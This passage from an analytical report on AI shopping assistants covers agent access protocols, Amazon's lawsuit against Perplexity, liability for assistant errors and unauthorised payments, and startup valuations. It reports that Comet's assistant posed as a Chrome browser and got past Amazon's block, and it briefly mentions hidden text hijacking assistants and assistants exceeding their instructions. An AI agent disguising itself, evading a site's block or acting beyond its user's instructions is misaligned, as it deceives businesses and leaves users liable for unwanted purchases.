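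In the jacket example, the shop could use Visa's standard to check that the visitor really is, say, Muse, but of the two, only Poppy would show whether this customer had agreed to a return. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) distinguishes them in much the same way but still rates the overlap as high. That seems right, because Poppy also identifies agents and lets a company choose which ones to admit.

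Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, called Visa's protocol a rival and noted that Stripe and Shopify had joined both. Three days later Visa joined Poppy as well, so "rival" was probably too strong. Stripe earns money when a payment succeeds and Shopify when its merchants sell something, whichever standard an agent uses. Supporting both standards takes some engineering time, but they could lose sales if they supported only the one that lost. Instinct hedged in a similar way by also launching a consent protocol with Decagon, a competitor of Sierra, on the day of Sierra's announcement.

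Poppy leaves payments to later extensions, probably because its partners already have their own payment systems. OpenAI and Stripe back one standard for checkout by agents, Google and Shopify back another, and Visa and Mastercard run the underlying card networks. Making them agree on payments first would have delayed the parts they could agree on, and an assistant can check an order or change a booking without paying. Version 1.0 has an extension, written with Shopify, that connects Poppy to the Google and Shopify standard, so an assistant can move from a signed-in session to an ordinary online checkout.

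Neely (2026), a business adviser in Sydney, argues in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that companies will make their money from the free standard through payments, default permissions and control of the session. Most customers will accept whichever permissions the screen recommends, so whoever sets the defaults largely sets the rules. Neely also worries that a company able to see sessions at many businesses would learn what people want before individual shops do, and could use this for advertising or to charge some customers more.

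### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Poppy works only for businesses that want agents. Amazon doesn't want most agents, and it has gone to court over one that used its site anyway.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon says it first asked Perplexity in November 2024 to stop sending shopping agents to its site, and that Perplexity agreed. In 2025, Comet's assistant appeared on the site, identifying itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon says it blocked the assistant that August, and that within a day Perplexity released an update that got past the block. Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California on 4 November 2025.

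Its claims rest on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Both forbid entering a computer system without authorisation. Everybody accepts that Comet's users gave permission, so the dispute is about whether the shop's permission is needed too.

Perplexity argues that it doesn't, because a user's assistant is an extension of the user and should have the same rights on a website, much as a shopper could hire someone to shop for them. It says login details stay on the user's device. Perplexity also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, since an assistant looking for the cheapest batteries ignores the sponsored ones.

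Amazon answers that a company buying on other people's behalf should do so openly and respect a shop's decision to refuse, as food delivery services do with restaurants. It argues that disguised agents put customers' accounts at risk and make shopping worse, for instance by missing a better delivery option. It also has to separate automated visits from human ones, because advertisers pay to reach people.

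On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to prove that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, that required Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, paused the order the following week, so Comet could continue shopping. It's unclear whether the Ninth Circuit had ruled on Perplexity's appeal by December 2026.

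An older Ninth Circuit decision helps Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company collected people's Facebook data with their permission and continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The court held that the users' permission was then no longer enough. For pages that need no login, *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) favors Perplexity. The same court found that collecting data from public profiles probably didn't break the hacking law. An agent comparing prices as a guest therefore has a stronger legal position than one that opens a customer's account, although a shop could still rely on its terms of use or block the agent.

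I think Amazon has the stronger case about Comet's disguise. If Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have decided openly whether to admit it, and customers could have judged that decision. Perplexity's point about competition still matters, because Amazon develops shopping agents too. Its Buy for Me feature buys products from other companies' websites for Amazon app users, and some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out. Perplexity made no such promise to shops that wanted to keep Comet out, but Amazon's position is less principled than its court papers suggest.

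Tab's assistant could open its own Amazon account instead of logging into a customer's, which would make its case less like Power Ventures. But Amazon can close that account, and if it sent Tab a cease-and-desist letter like the one Facebook sent Power Ventures, Tab would have much the same argument as Perplexity.

### When the assistant orders the wrong thing

A shop that lets assistants in also has to deal with their mistakes. Say a user asks for four tins of tomatoes, the assistant orders 14, and the grocer delivers 14.

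The user probably has to pay for what the assistant orders. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person looked at the order. A federal law, the E-Sign Act, similarly protects contracts made by "electronic agents", as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. Lawmakers wrote both around 2000 with simple ordering programs in mind. Despite the term "electronic agent", courts treat software as a tool, not as an agent in the way an employee is, and its user is generally responsible for what it does.

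Ordinary contract law can release a buyer from a mistake that the seller knew about or should have noticed. A grocer that receives an order for 1,400 tins from a small flat should ask whether it is a mistake, but an order for 14 wouldn't seem unusual.

The Uniform Act also lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with a seller's automated system. This applies only if the system gave them no chance to correct the error, and they must report it promptly, return the goods and not have used them. It's unclear whether this helps when the buyer's own assistant made the error, because the text covers an error by "the individual", which on a plain reading excludes the assistant. A customer could argue that the mistake began with their own unclear instruction. Even then, most checkouts show the basket before payment, which gives the buyer a chance to correct the error.

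Card disputes don't help much either. Federal law lets credit card customers challenge a charge for goods the shop didn't deliver as agreed, usually within 60 days of the statement, but the grocer delivered what the assistant ordered. US law also doesn't give people a general right to return things they bought online, so the user has to rely on the grocer's returns policy or ask the assistant's maker for the money.

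The maker may well refuse. Instinct's terms hold the user responsible for agreements the assistant makes. Stripe's wallet protects some Muse purchases against loss, damage and price drops, but that wouldn't obviously cover ten extra tins. A user could sue the maker for carelessness, but few people would do that over groceries, and many companies' terms limit what users can recover. Neely points out that a protocol can settle which assistants get access and still leave open who is responsible for a mistake.

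The customer has a stronger claim if the shop's agent makes the mistake. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled that Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot, and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a refund. That decision doesn't bind American courts, though I expect many of them to reason the same way.

### When the assistant pays without consent

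When a stranger uses a stolen credit card, federal law limits the customer's loss to $50. For a stolen debit card, the limit is $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report a fraudulent payment within 60 days after it appears on a statement can lose more. Visa and Mastercard usually promise to cover the remainder under their own rules.

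These protections apply only to unauthorised payments, so they generally don't cover a payment by someone who borrowed the customer's debit card. Under credit card law, a payment is authorised if the person who made it had real or apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had given a fuel card to the firm that managed its jet and told the firm which flights the card was for. The firm used the card for other flights, and a federal appeals court still made the company pay those charges.

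A bank would argue that an assistant with a stored card is in the same position as that firm. The customer handed over the card, the assistant went beyond its instructions, and the bank had no way of knowing. The customer could answer that the rules refer to a "person" and software isn't one. The bank could reply that the company running the software is legally a person and did receive the card. The bank's argument looks stronger to me when an assistant simply misunderstands a request and pays without asking. Keeping the goods weakens the customer's case further, because under both sets of rules a payment is unauthorised only if the customer gets no benefit from it.

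The case is different when hidden text hijacks an assistant. The official commentary on the debit card rules treats a payment as unauthorised if someone obtained the card or login through fraud or robbery. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied this to customers whom a caller had tricked into revealing their login details. Hijacking an assistant looks a lot like that trick, but the rules don't address fraud that fools the software instead of the customer, where the thief may never see the card number.

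When a customer wins a dispute over a fraudulent online payment, the card networks often take the money back from the shop, which has usually sent the goods by then. Shops therefore have good reason to turn away assistants that can't show what the customer approved.

Charles describes an optional extension to the October draft that would help. The company sends a numbered version of the proposed order, the user approves that exact version, and any change creates a new version that needs its own approval. If the honey replaced half of Thursday's dinner after the user said yes, the earlier approval would no longer apply. In November, version 1.0 still listed signed approvals, and payments tied to them, as future work. Without them, the best evidence in a dispute over a Tab order might be a text reading "yes" in Tab's own records, although the customer's complaint is likely to be against Tab.

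## What the $300 million valuation means

The $300 million valuation is a price for the whole company, worked out from what investors agreed to pay for part of it. Tab never received $300 million, so a customer with a complaint against Tab can't tell from the valuation whether the company could afford to pay them.

### How a startup gets its valuation

Suppose investors put $30 million into a startup and receive 10% of its shares. At that price, the whole company is worth $300 million. This is its post-money valuation, which includes the $30 million just invested. Its pre-money valuation is $270 million because it excludes that money.

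Tab didn't disclose how much it raised, so outsiders don't know what share of the company it sold or how much cash it has. As a hypothetical example, selling 3% at a $300 million valuation would have raised $9 million, while selling 20% would have raised $60 million. If Tab spent $1.5 million a month, the smaller sum would last six months and the larger one more than three years.

The valuation can also overstate what a company is worth. New investors usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company sells for a low price. The valuation is the price of those shares multiplied by the total number of shares, including the founders' and employees' ordinary shares, which lack that protection and are worth less. Some young startups instead raise money at first through contracts that convert into shares later, with a cap on the price,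 and quote the cap as their valuation. It's unclear whether Tab did this.

### What investors paid for similar companies

The table lists funding that Tab and four other makers of AI assistants reported in 2026. Each date is when the funding was announced or first reported.

| Company | Date | New money | Valuation | Share sold, if post-money | Explicitly post-money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poke | 8 April | $10 million | $300 million | 3.3% | Yes |
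| Instinct | 26 August | $250 million | $2.5 billion | 10% | No |
| Instinct | 28 September | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% | No |
| Tab | 7 October | Not disclosed | $300 million | Unknown | No |
| Town | 19 October | $108 million | $1 billion | 10.8% | No |
| Wabi | 29 October | $55 million | $1.25 billion | 4.4% | No |

Only Poke's figure is clearly post-money. Claw Times and Ben's Bites both describe it that way, but both rely on the same TechCrunch article, so they count as one source. Poke had ten staff at the time, so the valuation was $30 million per employee.

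The other rivals' figures come from the companies. Wabi (2026) published its own in a press release, and *Town raises $108M at $1B valuation for AI assistants that team up* (Dina, 2026) reports Town's announcement. Instinct gave its August figure to the Wall Street Journal, according to *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Startups tend to quote the post-money figure because it is larger, so these are probably post-money too. The distinction makes little difference here. If Town's $1 billion left out the new money, its investors got 9.7% of the company instead of 10.8%.

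Instinct's valuation rose very fast. Keenable's *Instinct has completed at least two funding rounds*, which summarises reporting by Forbes, gives a valuation of $50 million for the first round and more than $500 million for a $75 million round in early August. By the end of September investors were paying up to 20 times as much, for a free product that was still in early access. Competition among investors probably explains more of that increase than anything Instinct could have built in eight weeks.

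In August, Renbarger and Newcomer (2026) observed in *Amid Personal Assistant Investor Frenzy, Town Nears $1 Billion Valuation* that venture capitalists themselves seemed to be "the power users" of these assistants. Venture capitalists have crowded calendars, full inboxes and a lot of travel to book, so an assistant saves them more time than it would save most households. They may be overestimating how much other people want one.

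Tab's valuation was less than a third of Town's and 3% of Instinct's, but Town and Wabi had launched publicly, while Tab was still in private beta. Poke is the closest match, since it also worked by text message and had the same valuation. Poke had opened to the public only the month before.

### What Tab would have to earn

A reasonable guess at Tab's price is $20 a month, the same as Muse's cheaper plan. Jones (2024) reported that Ohai, an earlier assistant for organising family life, charged $25.

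With 100,000 subscribers at $20 a month, Tab would take in $24 million a year. The $300 million valuation is 12.5 times that revenue.

That would be a modest multiple by the standards of 2026. Cognition, the coding company that bought Poke, reached a $78 billion valuation in December with a revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) above $1.4 billion, according to *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about 56 times revenue. Town had reached seven figures in annual revenue, or less than $10 million, so its investors valued it at more than 100 times revenue.

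Tab would need about 22,000 subscribers to justify $300 million at Cognition's multiple, and 250,000 at five times revenue, which is more typical of a software company that is no longer growing quickly. Cognition is a generous comparison, because companies pay for its agent to do work that would otherwise take expensive programmers, whereas a household can cancel a $20 subscription when money is tight.

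Tab's investors need the company to become worth much more than $300 million, because venture capitalists expect most of their startups to fail and need large gains from the rest. If they want ten times their money, Tab has to become worth $3 billion. At 12.5 times revenue, that would take a million subscribers. Tab would need more subscribers if it sold new shares along the way, since each sale would reduce the earlier investors' portion.

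If Tab offers a free version, it may also need far more users than subscribers, because most users of a free service never pay. If one user in 20 upgraded, Tab would need two million users to have 100,000 subscribers.

Commission is the other obvious source of income, and Instinct has chosen it. *Instinct*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports that users had bought nearly $1 billion of goods and services through Instinct, about half of it travel. Instinct had earned nothing from these purchases and hadn't settled on a commission rate. A 2% commission on $1 billion of purchases would bring in $20 million, and Instinct's valuation is 500 times that.

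For Tab to earn $24 million a year from a 2% commission, users would have to spend $1.2 billion a year through it. With 100,000 users, that is $1,000 a month each. Groceries would be a poor place to start, because grocers make only a few cents of profit on each dollar of sales and can't easily pay two of them in commission. Hotels have long paid booking sites much higher commissions. Commission also tempts an assistant's maker to favour the shops that pay best, though charging every shop the same rate, which appears to be Instinct's plan, would reduce the temptation. Some useful jobs, such as summarising the inbox each morning, involve no purchase and so would earn no commission.

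### What a subscriber might cost

An ordinary software company spends very little to serve one more customer, but an assistant's maker pays for the language model every time a customer asks for something. Sacra lists browser sessions, phone calls, storage for the assistant's memory and staff to handle failed or sensitive errands among Instinct's other costs. Heath reported in August that Instinct was raising money partly to buy more computing power so it could admit people from its waiting list.

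Tab has not disclosed its costs, but published prices allow a rough estimate. The table shows costs for a light user who gets 90 replies a month and a heavy user who gets 900, using Meta's estimates of 2 cents for a simple reply and 9 cents for a complex one. The other assumptions are that a third of replies are complex, calls cost 10 cents a minute, and support averages 50 cents a subscriber. The card fee is Stripe's standard American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents.

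| Monthly item | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Language model | $3.90 | $39.00 |
| Phone calls (10 or 60 minutes) | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Support | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Card fee | $0.88 | $0.88 |
| Left over | $13.72 | −$26.38 |

If one subscriber in ten is a heavy user, 100,000 subscribers leave Tab about $11.7 million a year. If three in ten are, they leave about $2 million, and if a little over a third are, Tab loses money on the group. Tab still has to pay its engineers and cover advertising, virtual machines and any messaging fees out of what remains.

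The language model could cost much more than Meta's estimates suggest, because they are for a business answering its customers. An errand that involves reading 40 web pages needs far more computing than an answer about opening hours. Phone calls could also be expensive, since 40 minutes on hold with an airline would cost $4 at the assumed rate, a fifth of the monthly subscription.

Companies that already charge make heavy users pay more. Muse has its $100 subscription, and Town sells teams a shared pool of credits and charges extra beyond it. Sacra's *Town as Organizational Assistant Infrastructure* says Town's pricing suits a product that one recruiter may use hundreds of times while colleagues barely use it. Families are less likely to accept charges based on use, since someone who has to think about credits before asking for a dentist's appointment may just call the dentist.

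Costs should also fall. Sacra expects Instinct's margins to start below those of established software companies and improve if it can use smaller models, reuse its method for common errands and connect to shops directly instead of clicking through their websites. A Tab subscriber who loses the company money in 2026 might be profitable two years later, provided that the subscriber doesn't start giving Tab more work.

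### Why investors pay these prices

a16z, the venture capital firm also known as Andreessen Horowitz, set out the case when it led Town's $55 million round in June. It expects personal assistants to be among the "defining consumer software categories of the next decade", and thinks the winner will be the company that earns enough trust to hold a user's information and do more and more of their work. The firm was explaining its own investment, so it had every reason to sound confident. But if it is right about trust, a company like Tab, which sells itself on safety, has a way to win without having the most features.

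The market is large, but its size doesn't explain why customers would choose Tab over its competitors. Fortune (2026) put worldwide sales of AI assistants at $16 billion in 2024 and projected $74 billion by 2033. Jean-Denis Greze, Town's chief executive, talks of "a trillion-plus in revenue" from more than a billion office workers. Tab's hypothetical $24 million would be 0.03% of the $74 billion, but almost any startup can make its target look easy this way.

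Improvements in language models strengthen the case for the valuation. A startup that uses another company's model benefits from each improvement without paying for the research, so errands its assistant fails at in spring may work by autumn. Facebook's assistant, M, didn't have this advantage. But Tab's competitors can also use the improved models on the day they are released.

The largest prize is becoming people's default assistant. An assistant that knows a family's allergies, shops, dentist and passwords is hard to replace, and it learns more with each errand. Instinct's early numbers suggest that people do come to rely on an assistant. The company told Sacra that 40% of its users had shared a credit card after three weeks and that 10% invite somebody on any given day. Not every invitation can be bringing in a new user, because Instinct would then double in size about once a week. Many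 presumably go unanswered or lead to the waiting list.

Fortune reported in June that, over two months, Town kept 99% of the users who had built at least one custom automation. People who go to that trouble have already decided that they like the product. Town had nearly 10,000 users then, and 70% to 80% of their use was for work. Employers may pay for that use, which helps Town's case more than Tab's.

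Investors can justify a $300 million valuation without believing that Tab will probably succeed. If a leading assistant is worth $10 billion, as Instinct was valued, then a 3% chance of becoming one is worth $300 million on average, even if Tab is otherwise worth nothing. Investors would want better odds, since their money is locked up for years. The calculation also depends on Instinct's valuation, which other investors set a few weeks earlier by similar reasoning and which no revenue yet supports.

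### Reasons to doubt them

Tab has many competitors, and its product sounds much like theirs. Dotson counted roughly a dozen prominent agents trying to become people's permanent assistant, including ChatGPT, Siri, and agents from small companies such as Wajo and Ollie. Muse is free for most people, so Tab has to persuade them to pay for something similar or find another source of income.

Customers can leave an assistant they text as easily as they joined it, by texting a rival's number instead. Their only reason to stay is what the old assistant remembers about them, and much of that fits in a message. For example, a customer could ask Tab to write down everything it knows about the family's groceries, then paste the answer into a rival such as Muse.

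An assistant with years of access to someone's email learns a great deal that that person would struggle to write down. Tab's assistant, if it keeps to its own accounts, learns mostly what the user tells it. That limit makes Tab safer but also easier to abandon, which gives its investors another reason to want it to have access to users' email.

The larger companies can also copy whatever works. Sacra notes that OpenAI has been connecting ChatGPT to Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook and other services and letting it run scheduled tasks. Matuschak, a software researcher, had the same worry about Dot, an earlier AI companion that remembered its users, and expected OpenAI to add similar memory features within months. OpenAI did add them, and Dot closed in October 2025. Its two founders said they wanted to take it in different directions, so OpenAI may not have been the cause.

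Greze argues that Town can compete with Google's and Microsoft's assistants while depending on their services. Superhuman sells an email program that competes with Gmail, and Google hasn't shut it out. Notion earns hundreds of millions of dollars although Google gives away Docs. These are fair examples, but many customers use both companies' tools for hours a day at work, and people have less reason to pay $20 for an assistant that orders groceries once a week. WhatsApp's ban on rival assistants is also more recent than these examples, and it shows that a platform can shut competitors out.

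### The price of Poke

Investors valued Poke at $300 million in April, the same valuation as Tab's, and Cognition bought it four months later. AInauten gave an unconfirmed price in the low nine figures. That usually means somewhat more than $100 million, so Cognition probably paid less than the April valuation.

If Tab were sold for $150 million, the investors who paid $10 million for 3.3% of the company in April would own a share worth $5 million. If they held standard preferred shares, they could take back their $10 million instead, and everybody else would divide the remaining $140 million. They would then break even, while investors who joined in 2025 may have bought at a lower price and would make a profit. The founders would do very well for a ten-person company less than a year after its first launch.

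The form of payment isn't public, but if Cognition paid partly in its own shares, the sellers may have done even better, because Cognition's valuation tripled between May and December.

If Tab is sold, the buyer's plans will matter more to users than the price. Cognition bought Poke to improve its coding agent, which has little to do with personal tasks such as making dentist appointments. American companies' privacy policies commonly let them transfer customer data to a buyer, and the new owner can usually change the terms for the future. A different company could therefore decide whether to keep the promises about data that led someone to choose Tab.
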